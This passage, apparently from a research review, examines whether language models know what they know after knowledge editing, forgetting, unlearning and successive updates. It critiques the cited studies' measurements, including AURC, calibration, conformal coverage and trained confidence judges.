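MEMIT did less damage outside its target than fine-tuning did in most of the same study's experiments. But the fine-tuning used 5,000 questions and the MEMIT edit only 200, so the difference may reflect the size of the update as well as the method.

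### Weighing memory against a document

Larger numbers of edits can affect unedited facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the original model had recalled confidently and correctly. Each test put a short passage before the question, and the model had to choose between the answer it remembered and the answer in the passage.

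There were four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one presented a different answer as a genuine update, one simply asserted a false answer, and one backed a false answer with an unsupported appeal to authority. For question q and passage c, Anand measured the model's preference by

M(q, c) = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

An M of 2 means the alternative is about seven times as probable as the remembered answer, and an M of −2 means the opposite. The absolute value of M serves as the model's confidence in its choice.

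Anand tested whether that confidence was useful by ranking the decisions from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The area under the resulting curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, and lower is better. Halving every M would not change the ranking or the AURC. The AURC gets worse only when wrong decisions move up the ranking or the model makes more of them.

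| Change to the model | Score on MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise, same size as the edits | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Random noise, most severe | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 edits with a low-rank adapter | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The model edited with a cautiously tuned adapter scored exactly the same as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects where guessing scores 25%, but it had become much worse at deciding when to believe a passage. On passages with a plain false claim, the spread of its preferences across facts had also shrunk by 36%, so its choices depended less on the particular fact. Anand reports in the abstract, without naming the editing method, that error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three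 times the rise in overall error. A developer who let the model act only when it was confident would see more of the damage than one who looked at overall accuracy.

The adapter made the model keep to its remembered answers more, while MEMIT made it follow passages more. Both increased AURC by about the same amount, so a general shift towards or away from relying on passages doesn't fully explain the increase.

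### How strong is this evidence?

When Anand repeated the tests with no edit, the results matched the originals exactly, so the measurement itself doesn't create the effect. Random noise of the same size as the edits had almost no effect. Stronger noise raised AURC, but even when it lowered the MMLU score to 37.25%, it did less harm than either set of edits.

The unchanged MMLU score makes the adapter look less harmful than it was. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.80 to 28.96. On average, the edited model gave each next token about a third of the probability that the original model did. The most severe noise raised perplexity by a similar amount and did about four fifths as much harm to AURC, so general damage could account for a large part of the adapter's effect. The published MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a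 sample of 400 questions. If so, the unchanged score means that both models answered the same number of questions correctly, and the score has a standard error of more than two points.

MEMIT provides stronger evidence of a specific effect. It lowered the MMLU score by about two points and raised perplexity only to 11.49, yet it worsened AURC more than the most severe noise did. The harm came from the combined changes to five layers. Changing any one layer alone had almost no effect, and removing any one of the five changes undid about half of the shrinkage in spread.

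Another control used the same editing procedure but trained each fact towards an answer from a different fact. With an aggressively tuned adapter and 100 edits, this nonsense training shrank the spread as much as the real edits did, so Anand treats that adapter's results as an artifact of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits the control ruined the model and was no longer informative. The published list of runs has no such control for the cautiously tuned adapter, so that adapter's effect could also come from the training procedure rather than the new facts.

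The result with the unchanged MMLU score comes from a single run. In other runs, Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in different orders. With MEMIT on Qwen, AURC rose by 0.102 in one order and 0.107 in another. With the cautious adapter on Mistral 7B, it rose by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three orders, a threefold variation in size. The effect also persisted when the questions were reworded and when the edited and tested facts shared no relation type.

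In much of the research on editing, the usual measure of edit success can also miss severe damage to the model. Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to chance on MMLU, while the measure of edit success stayed at 100%. One of the three, AlphaEdit on Qwen, kept an MMLU score of 51.75% when the edits were made in a different order. Confidence scores from a model that has fallen to chance are weak evidence of how editing affects self-knowledge.

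These experiments don't measure whether a model knows which questions it can answer without help. Anand gives the model a passage and two possible answers, then checks whether it chooses the right one. The original model knew all 174 facts, so the test can't show whether it can distinguish facts it knows from facts it doesn't. A model could know which questions it can answer and still accept false passages too easily. It could also choose well between passages only because it recognises unreliable writing.

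A model's ability to judge its own answers overlaps with its ability to handle evidence. A model that can tell its firm memories from its weak ones has good reason to resist a false passage when its memory is firm and accept it when its memory is weak. But the expected calibration error of the adapter-edited model's own MMLU answers hardly changed, from 0.296 before the edits to 0.299 after, so a model's confidence in its own answers can look stable while its handling of evidence gets worse.

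The damage also appeared in a stress test where the model had to use documents from a search system, and every question came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the adapter and 45.4% with MEMIT. The strength of the model's preference helped predict which questions it would get wrong after the adapter edits (AUROC 0.701), but not after the MEMIT edits (0.513).

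### Is low confidence in an edit a mistake?

When a model gives the new answer to 67% of reworded questions with an average confidence of 53%, it is underconfident on those questions. But someone who edits a fact usually wants the model to use it however the question comes up, and by that standard the model's confidence can be too high. After ROME edits, Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of about 93% on questions in their original wording. It answered 99% of these correctly but only 67% of the reworded ones, so its confidence was slightly too low for the original wording but far too high as an estimate of how often it would answer correctly when the question was reworded.

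There is also good evidence that the old fact often remains in the model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits that score almost perfectly on the usual tests but leave the model prone to give the original answer. The paper traces this partly to attention heads in later layers that still carry the original fact. ROME and MEMIT don't change those heads. If two answers are competing inside the network, a moderate probability for the new one reasonably reflects that.

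Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models use the meaning of a new fact or only associate a name with a word. They used MEMIT to edit facts in Llama 3 8B, for example changing Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, and then had the model complete sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one dataset, the model gave the new answer 98% of the time in the ordinary sentence and 69% of the time in the negated one, where that answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a collapse on all four datasets, but on one the figures were 78% and 6%. Language models also have trouble with negation in general, and the main comparison doesn't include an unedited model.

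Their second test comes closer to measuring self-knowledge, because it resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). The researchers put the new answer into a full statement and asked the model whether it was true. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer for 93% of the facts but judged only 37% of the statements true. A developer relying on the true/false judgment would reject most of the successful edits as wrong, although that judgment may fairly reflect everything else the model has learned about the subject.

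In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with three methods. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions that included both the old and new answers as options, and in some versions "uncertain" as well.

| Method | Writes the new answer | Log-probability lead of new answer over old | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after reading a passage for the old answer |
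|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18% | – | 34% | 14% |
| AlphaEdit | 78% | 14.4 | 79% | 6% |
| RLEdit | 73% | 8.2 | 42% | 16% |
| UltraEdit | 59% | 3.0 | 37% | 15% |

With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model often wrote the new answer but chose it only slightly more often than the unedited model did. The text describes both as falling below the unedited model, which doesn't match these figures. The model also chose "uncertain" much more often after these edits, which seems appropriate for a fact it gives in one format but not in another.

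The answer probabilities were a poorer guide. They ranked the three methods in the right order, but RLEdit's lead of 8.2 means that the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, even though the model chose the new answer less than half the time on those facts. AlphaEdit's edits were more successful, but a single kind of contrary evidence reduced how often the model chose the new answer from 79% to 6%. When the researchers replaced these facts with false ones and then edited the true ones back in, the model chose the true answer only 57% of the time.

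Gu, Zhang and colleagues looked for instability after just one edit. They asked for the edited fact in several paraphrases, sampled several answers to each, and combined two kinds of uncertainty, the variation among answers to the same wording and the variation between wordings. They report the relative increase:

ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before

Uncertainty rose after editing for every combination of model, method and dataset tested. With ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it rose by 12% to 86%. The usual measures had missed this partly because they check only the first token of an answer, so they count the answer as correct even if it goes wrong immediately after.

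Gu, Zhang and colleagues had people rate the model's answers to 20 edited questions and to related ones, to check whether the extra uncertainty was warranted. Ratings fell after editing with all three methods, so the uncertainty did accompany worse answers. But uncertainty and answer quality matched less closely than the researchers suggest, because ROME caused the largest increase in uncertainty (54%, against 43% for MEMIT), while MEMIT caused the largest average fall in ratings.

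Whether an edit is shallow also depends on the test. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning tasks. In Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 93% to 50% after training with a low-rank adapter. For MEMIT edits in the older model GPT-J, it fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning. AlphaEdit edits generally decayed more than MEMIT edits, even though AlphaEdit did best when the old and new answers competed. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but if the edits that decay under fine-tuning aren't the ones that fail when answers compete, no single confidence score could predict both weaknesses.

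Judging by these results, low average confidence in edited facts seems justified more often than mistaken. For a developer, though, the average matters less than whether the model is least confident about the edits that will fail. The MEMIT test by Fu and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, and in that test the model's judgment separated successful edits from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.553.

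## Does a model notice what it has forgotten?

An edit changes an answer deliberately, but ordinary training on new material can also make a model unintentionally lose answers it used to get right. If the model judges what it knows by whether the names in a question are familiar, it will stay confident about the questions it can no longer answer. Researchers have learned a lot about how networks forget, but they have hardly tested whether a model's judgment of its own knowledge changes when it forgets.

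### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen compared forgetting in neural networks with forgetting in people. French (1999) describes the comparison in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory for the first list declined fairly gradually as they learned the second.

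McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on 17 sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. (The zero presumably excludes 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.) The loss was just as abrupt when they more closely imitated the experiment with syllables and adjectives.

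This happens because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Correcting an error on a new input also changes the output for any old input that overlaps with it. Kaplan and colleagues explained the interference between similar place names this way. Sums such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 overlap because both contain a 5. If the network practised both sets together, training would correct the damage as it arose. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the practice material can be text the model generated itself, provided the model has enough capacity for both the old and the new material.

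Pretraining makes networks less forgetful. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught BERT, an early language model, 23 types of fact one after another, such as people's native languages, and then repeated the cycle. Without pretraining, the model's accuracy on one type often fell to about zero as soon as it began the next, and repetition hardly helped. The pretrained version also forgot at first, but after several cycles it retained every type. In the early cycles, seemingly forgotten facts sometimes came back after the model had learned something unrelated, which suggests that training had not erased them.

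### Memories that are stored but not retrieved

Psychologists have long distinguished between losing a memory and failing to find it. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) read lists of words to 929 high-school students, naming the category before each word or group of words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the others did so with the category names in front of them.

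The category names helped most on a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they raised recall by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 36. Both groups had the same experience until the test began, so the students who weren't given the names must have had the extra words in memory but been unable to produce them. Guessing explains little of the effect. For one list, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses would add 0.16 correct words, less than a tenth of the actual difference.

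They called a memory available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Koriat uses "accessibility" differently, to mean how much comes to mind, whether right or wrong.

### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same distinction in a network. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

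To find out whether the facts were still there, the researchers took copies of the model at different points and trained each one briefly on half of the old questions. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose answers this training couldn't have supplied. A copy taken after the first 150 steps still got nearly all of the test questions right, and one taken at the end of training got 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model had kept the facts but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply what it knows to the task.

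Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model could recover some forgotten facts without any practice on old questions. They split the possible answers to each kind of question, such as the names of home towns, into two groups. The model learned about one set of people with answers from the first group and another set with answers from the second. It then trained only on new people, all with answers from the second group. Recall of facts about the first set collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people, partly recovered as it learned about them, and then slowly declined.

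Their explanation starts from what all the questions have in common. In a simplified model, the key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much they share. Two keys then overlap by about α, so each step of training on new facts pushes the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction. Suppose that for one person, the model gives Boston a score of 8, Denver 5 and Lyon 4, and that the new people all come from cities in Lyon's group. If the push adds 6 points to every city in that group, the model answers "Lyon". But Boston is still ahead of Denver, and subtracting the 6 points would restore the right answer.

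The network also rescales each internal state to a fixed size, so a large common part leaves less room for what is specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the common part interferes with answers about them too, and further training shrinks it. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and which training doesn't reverse.

Palit and colleagues confirmed this in a trained network by subtracting the average change in the scores of the old facts, which eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. Recall of previously known facts fell in both cases, but it recovered by itself only with the invented people. With the products, the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common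 push stays useful and training never reverses it. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

They tested only one pretrained model, OLMo 2, but *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, while the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

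### What a correct judgment would be

The right judgment depends on which of these two kinds of forgetting has occurred and on what the model has to judge. The last column shows the judgment a model would make if it relied only on how familiar the question is.

| State of the fact | Can the model answer now? | Could it recognise the answer, or recover it with help? | Judgment from familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
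| Stored and retrieved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored but not retrieved | No | Often | Yes |
| Erased | No | No | Yes |

Self-knowledge as defined here concerns the first question, so "I can't answer that" is correct for both kinds of forgetting. Hart's participants instead judged whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall, so "I know it" was accurate for a fact that was stored but not retrieved. A signal that detects stored facts would suit Hart's test, but it would produce illusions in a model that has to decide whether to answer a user.

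The correct judgment about whether the model knows an answer can also change several times while the question stays equally familiar. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, the model could answer many of the old questions before training, lost those answers during the collapse, regained some during the recovery, and later lost some of these for good. The experiment didn't measure the model's confidence. The common push might also disturb whatever internal signal the judgment depends on, which would make confidence in all the old facts go wrong together.

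A model that correctly says it doesn't know a fact has not necessarily noticed forgetting it, because the same reply would be correct if it had never learned the fact. Its weights hold no record of the answers an earlier version gave, so it could recognise a loss only from traces, such as finding a name very familiar but being unable to answer the question about it.

### An old threshold for new scores

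One recent result looks like evidence that models fail to notice forgetting. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models on a series of tasks and measured their uncertainty with conformal prediction. This method gives a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, here 90%.

Constructing the sets requires questions with known answers. Each question's score is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With 1,000 questions, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every answer with a score up to the threshold. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, will be at least 90% on average if the new questions resemble the old ones and the model hasn't changed.

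Suppose the threshold is about 3, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.05. The table shows one question before and after fine-tuning on something else.

| Answer | Probability before | In the set? | Probability after | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | Yes | 0.07 | Yes |
| C (right) | 0.07 | Yes | 0.02 | No |
| D | 0.03 | No | 0.01 | No |

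The model gives A the highest probability both times, so its accuracy is the same. But its probabilities have become more extreme, and the old threshold now excludes the right answer. If this happens on many questions, coverage falls even though accuracy stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues report that coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy across the seven series of classification tasks, though their average losses of 20.6 points for coverage and 5.4 for accuracy imply a slightly higher ratio. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage dropped from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Methods designed to prevent forgetting did little to preserve coverage. On the hardest series, also training the model on 5% of the old examples cut the loss of accuracy to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

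In one of the smaller models, changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in lost coverage, whereas the shift in the distribution of scores explained 89%. The second figure is partly a result of the definitions, since coverage is the share of scores below the threshold. Still, it shows that the probabilities can change a lot without changing which answer is most probable.

None of this shows a model failing to notice that it has lost a fact. The largest drop in that smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, came after training on film reviews, when coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. But the model hadn't yet trained on that task, and its accuracy was 30%, about what guessing among three answers would give, so it had almost nothing to forget.

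Shihab and colleagues describe the problem as a stale threshold. Refitting the threshold to the updated model's scores, which they call calibration replay, typically brought coverage back to within two percentage points of 90%. That makes the sets reliable again, but it doesn't mean that the model's scores show which answers it has lost, because even scores unrelated to the right answer can reach 90% coverage if the sets are large enough.

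### Knowledge removed on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model to forget, for example when it has learned private data or hazardous biology. Removing such knowledge is called unlearning. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses,

loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

where the first penalises the model for retaining the unwanted material, the second protects everything else, and λ sets the balance. After successful unlearning, the model should say that it doesn't know.

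A model usually doesn't notice what it has forgotten. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology. Two of the methods, RMU and BLUR, scramble the model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted subject. The table shows how often models declined to answer, and how often they declined again when the researchers repeated the question.

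| Method | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Judging by multiple-choice tests, RMU removed the knowledge effectively, but the model declined to answer slightly less often than before. Most of its answers on the subject were therefore illusions in the sense used here. For example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, it made up a description.

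A model trained to say "I don't know" can make the opposite error, declining questions it could answer. One such method made a model decline often, but the model still chose the right answers on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it had kept the knowledge. ReVa, a method from Gu, Du and colleagues, pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern taken from refusals, which made it decline more consistently. But the push applies to everything in the unwanted subject, so the model may be responding to the subject rather than to a gap in its knowledge. Ruling this out would require comparing how the model responds to questions on the subject that it can still answer with how it responds to those it can't.

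A control in the same study shows that an "I don't know" reply can be mistaken for self-knowledge. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Some models chose it very often after gradient ascent, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the right answers. They chose the fifth option about as often when it said "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the options, one of these models chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

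Token probabilities don't establish whether the model is uncertain either, because they depend on how the knowledge was removed. Gradient ascent left models extremely confident in their first token, sometimes an irrelevant or rare one. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that instead trains the model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible on the unwanted material. The resulting model sometimes produces strings that aren't language, which a developer could convert into "I don't know". Its probabilities do signal missing knowledge, but only because it was trained to produce that signal.

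### What unlearning leaves behind

A model that no longer gives a fact when asked directly may still be able to work it out. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, had two models unlearn 200 facts each and then searched them for related facts. They asked about each fact with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it finds all three equally likely. For the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, unlearning raised the entropy from 0.25 to 1.13. But the model was still fairly sure that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44). A stronger model could infer the original fact from these two.

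When Wei and colleagues took related facts into account, most of the unlearning methods looked at least 20% less effective. A separate, more capable model drew the inferences from those facts, so the experiment doesn't show that the unlearned model could do so alone. If it could, "unknown" would be a fair report of what it can recall but would leave out what it can answer after some reasoning.

A network can also keep skills that it no longer shows. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama 2 on random answers to make it forget tasks. On some tasks, it forgot only the training examples and still answered similar questions accurately. On others, its answers became nearly random, but probes could still recover the correct answers from its internal activity.

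*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses probes on the original and the unlearned model to flag questions where some knowledge remains. It reports that models can stay confident about material they were supposed to forget. This confidence is a failure of unlearning, but it may be accurate self-knowledge if the model can still answer.

### How few direct tests there are

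A direct test would record which questions a model answers correctly, train it further until it can no longer answer some of them, and then ask it whether it can answer each one. If the model can tell what it has forgotten, its confidence should fall on the forgotten facts and stay high on the ones it still knows. Comparing the forgotten facts with equally hard questions it never answered correctly would show whether forgotten facts leave a false sense of knowing. No known study does all of this.

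Several studies come close to testing whether a model notices what it has forgotten. Wang and colleagues separated facts lost between checkpoints from facts gained, but they compared the two versions' confidence in their answers without testing whether the later version could detect that it had lost a fact. Fu and colleagues asked models before and after fine-tuning whether they could answer questions, but didn't report results for the lost facts separately.

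O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied what remains of facts a model has forgotten. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold enough. By the end, the model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts when the training repeated each fact in only two fixed formats, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact. How well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned the later facts, not on how it had learned that fact.

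They also measured the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. They used a logarithmic scale where 0 is the value before the model learned the fact and 1 is the value immediately afterward. In 54 cases from the repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact, but the median value was still 0.69. Of the model's 327 wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. Similarly, a person who has learned a second list of pairs may respond to a cue from the first list with the answer from the second.

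A judge that relied on how likely a statement sounds would therefore tend to count facts as known when the model can no longer use them. O'Neill and colleagues didn't ask the model for such a judgment. They also caution that one sentence's probability is indirect evidence, and that they haven't shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered. Some of the remaining 0.69 might come from the model having learned what such statements generally look like.

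The evidence on learning is more encouraging. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the set to about 50%. They then trained it to judge its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia. Its judgments on the fictional questions still reached a d′ of 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that the judgments draw on the new knowledge and not on familiar wording.

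Familiarity could still explain part of the result. Most of the fictional questions the model could answer were probably ones it had seen in training, so they were also more familiar. Forgotten facts would be a stricter test, because the model has seen those questions too but can no longer answer them.

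## Can self-knowledge be retrained to follow each update?

Judgment training repaired much of the damage in the fine-tuning experiments, but it fitted the judge to one version of the model. A developer who updates a model every month needs a judge that also works on the next version. They could retrain the judge after each update, adjust only its cut-off between "yes" and "no", or leave it unchanged and hope it still works. These options require very different amounts of work, and researchers have tested few of them on more than one update.

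### Correcting only the wrong words

Fu and colleagues train two separate low-rank adapters on the same frozen model, one to hold the new facts and the other to produce the yes/no judgment. In the first of three stages, they try to teach the facts while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

They sample 32 responses from the model to each of 5,000 trivia questions. Where a response contains a wrong answer, they replace only the wrong words. For example, the model might write that *Pride and Prejudice* is a nineteenth-century novel and that its author was probably Charlotte Brontë. They change the name to Jane Austen and keep the rest. Training then applies only to the tokens of the answer:

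loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question, the text before it)

The surrounding text is the model's own, so training doesn't push it towards a different style of reply. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.3% to 62.6% after this kind of correction, but fell to 45.2% after ordinary answer training. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell in both cases, from 79.8% to 65.3% after the correction and to 36.8% after ordinary training.

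In the main experiment, the correction method also used one fifth the learning rate of ordinary training. The lower rate may explain part of the method's advantage.

### Training the judge on every stage of the update

As the model learns the facts, Fu and colleagues save a series of intermediate versions. In the second stage, they freeze these versions and train a single judge on all of them. They record whether each version answers each question correctly, and the judge learns to predict that record:

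loss = −average over questions q and versions t of log P(yₜ(q) | q, version t)

Here yₜ(q) is "yes" if version t gets the question right and "no" if it doesn't. A question the model learns to answer halfway through is labeled "no" for the early versions and "yes" for the later ones. The question's wording stays the same, so the judge can't fit both labels from the wording alone. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on several pretraining checkpoints for a similar reason.

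A judge trained only on the final version would see few examples of failure, because by then the model answers 97% of the training questions correctly. Training on all the versions supplies more, but the judge still sees many examples of learning and very few of forgetting. Accuracy on these questions rises from 68% to 97%, so at most about 3% of them can be facts that the model knew at the start and had lost by the end.

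### Rewarding the judgment and the answer together

The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, then "yes" or "no", then either an answer or an explanation of why it can't answer. The main rewards depend on whether the training data marks the question as one the model can answer.

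| Marked as answerable? | Judgment | What the model writes next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | +2.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong answer | −1.5 |
| Yes | No | Anything | −1.0 |
| No | No | Valid explanation | +0.5 |
| No | No | Invalid explanation | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | Wrong answer | −2.0 |

These numbers imply a cut-off probability above which "yes" earns more than "no". Let p be the chance that a question is answerable, and suppose the model answers every answerable question correctly and every other question wrongly, and always gives valid explanations. Then "yes" earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average, and "no" earns −p + 0.5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 5/11, or about 45%, so "yes" earns slightly more when the chances are even.

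### What each stage achieved

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that were not in the training set.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After correcting answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After training the judge | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After the joint reward | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

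Most of the improvement came from the second stage. The gain in AUROC is reliable, since four runs of the first two stages averaged 0.777 and varied little. But accuracy rose only in the run shown in the table, and the other three runs ended slightly below the original model's 67.2%. Even after all three stages, the model still answers "yes" to 43% of the questions it gets wrong.

The third stage also has a drawback, which appeared in a test with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The judge from the second stage gave graded scores, so a developer could set a cut-off to answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. After training with the joint reward, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off made little difference.

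EliCal, a method that trains an adapter to express confidence, scored 0.810 on the original model before any update. The three stages therefore brought the updated model to a level that EliCal had already reached without an update. However, EliCal's adapter changes the model's answers as well as its confidence. It lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 62.2% on trivia and from 81% to 50% on a set of easy science questions.

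EliCal scored only 0.618 after the model's answers had been corrected, but Fu and colleagues used an adapter with much less training for that test, so the drop exaggerates the effect of the update. They also attached EliCal's published adapter to a model that had been through ordinary answer training, and it scored 0.644. This is a fairer test of the adapter, though ordinary training had badly damaged the model.

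The benefit was much smaller on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Fu and colleagues' full three-stage procedure raised AUROC from 0.629 before the update to 0.647. With 1,000 test questions, that gain is about as large as the standard error of a single score. Ordinary answer training had lowered AUROC to 0.585, so the procedure prevented a loss but added little to the original score.

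### Three updates in a row

In the most direct test of whether a judge must be retrained, Fu and colleagues split the 5,000 questions into three groups and taught the model one group per update. They trained one judge after the first update and then froze it, and they retrained another after every update. After each update, they tested both judges on the same 1,000 new questions.

| Update | Accuracy on the facts just taught | Accuracy on new questions | Frozen judge: AUROC, illusions | Retrained judge: AUROC, illusions |
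|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% → 97% | 65.9% | 0.798, 46% | 0.798, 46% |
| Second | 68% → 94% | 64.4% | 0.776, 69% | 0.800, 20% |
| Third | 63% → 94% | 66.1% | 0.754, 75% | 0.797, 20% |

The frozen judge's ranking got only a little worse, but its illusion rate rose by 30 percentage points. Most of that rise probably comes from its cut-off. Fu and colleagues don't report omissions for this test, but one can estimate them by assuming bell curves of equal width, since then

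d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

By this estimate, the frozen judge's omissions fell from about 14% to 5%, so it answered "yes" more often to every kind of question. Moving its cut-off after the third update to bring omissions back to 14% would lower the illusion rate to about 54%, undoing some 21 points of the 30-point rise. The other 8 or 9 points reflect a loss of discrimination, which changing the cut-off cannot repair.

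By the same estimate, the retrained judge improves on the frozen one by less than the illusion rates alone suggest. Its AUROC hardly changed, so if its illusion rate fell from 46% to 20%, its omission rate must have risen, to roughly 38%. After the third update, it would then make slightly more mistakes in total than the frozen judge, because the model gets about two thirds of the questions right and a rise in false doubts therefore adds more mistakes than an equal fall in illusions removes. Retraining still preserved the ranking, which is the harder thing to recover.

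In a separate small experiment, Fu and colleagues also found that a judge's ranking stays reliable for longer than its cut-off. They applied one fixed judge to successive versions of a model from a single update, and the judge's AUROC stayed above 0.80 throughout. Omissions were more common in the early versions, and illusions in the later ones.

The tests don't show whether either judge can recognise forgetting, because Fu and colleagues again report no results for a contrast set. They test the judges on all 1,000 questions together, and for most of those the correct judgment is probably the same after every update.

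### Resetting the threshold

If much of the damage is to the cut-off, a developer can repair it without any training. Calibration replay, proposed by Shihab and colleagues, does this for prediction sets, which should contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each task, the developer keeps about 200 questions with known answers and never trains on them. After each update, the new model scores the right answers to these questions, and the developer resets the task's cut-off using those scores. With 200 questions, the new cut-off is the 181st smallest score.

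The method is reliable because training affects the stored questions and future ones alike, as long as it has included neither. A future question's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the stored scores, so it falls at or below the 181st with probability at least 181/201, just over 90%. This holds however much the update has changed the model.

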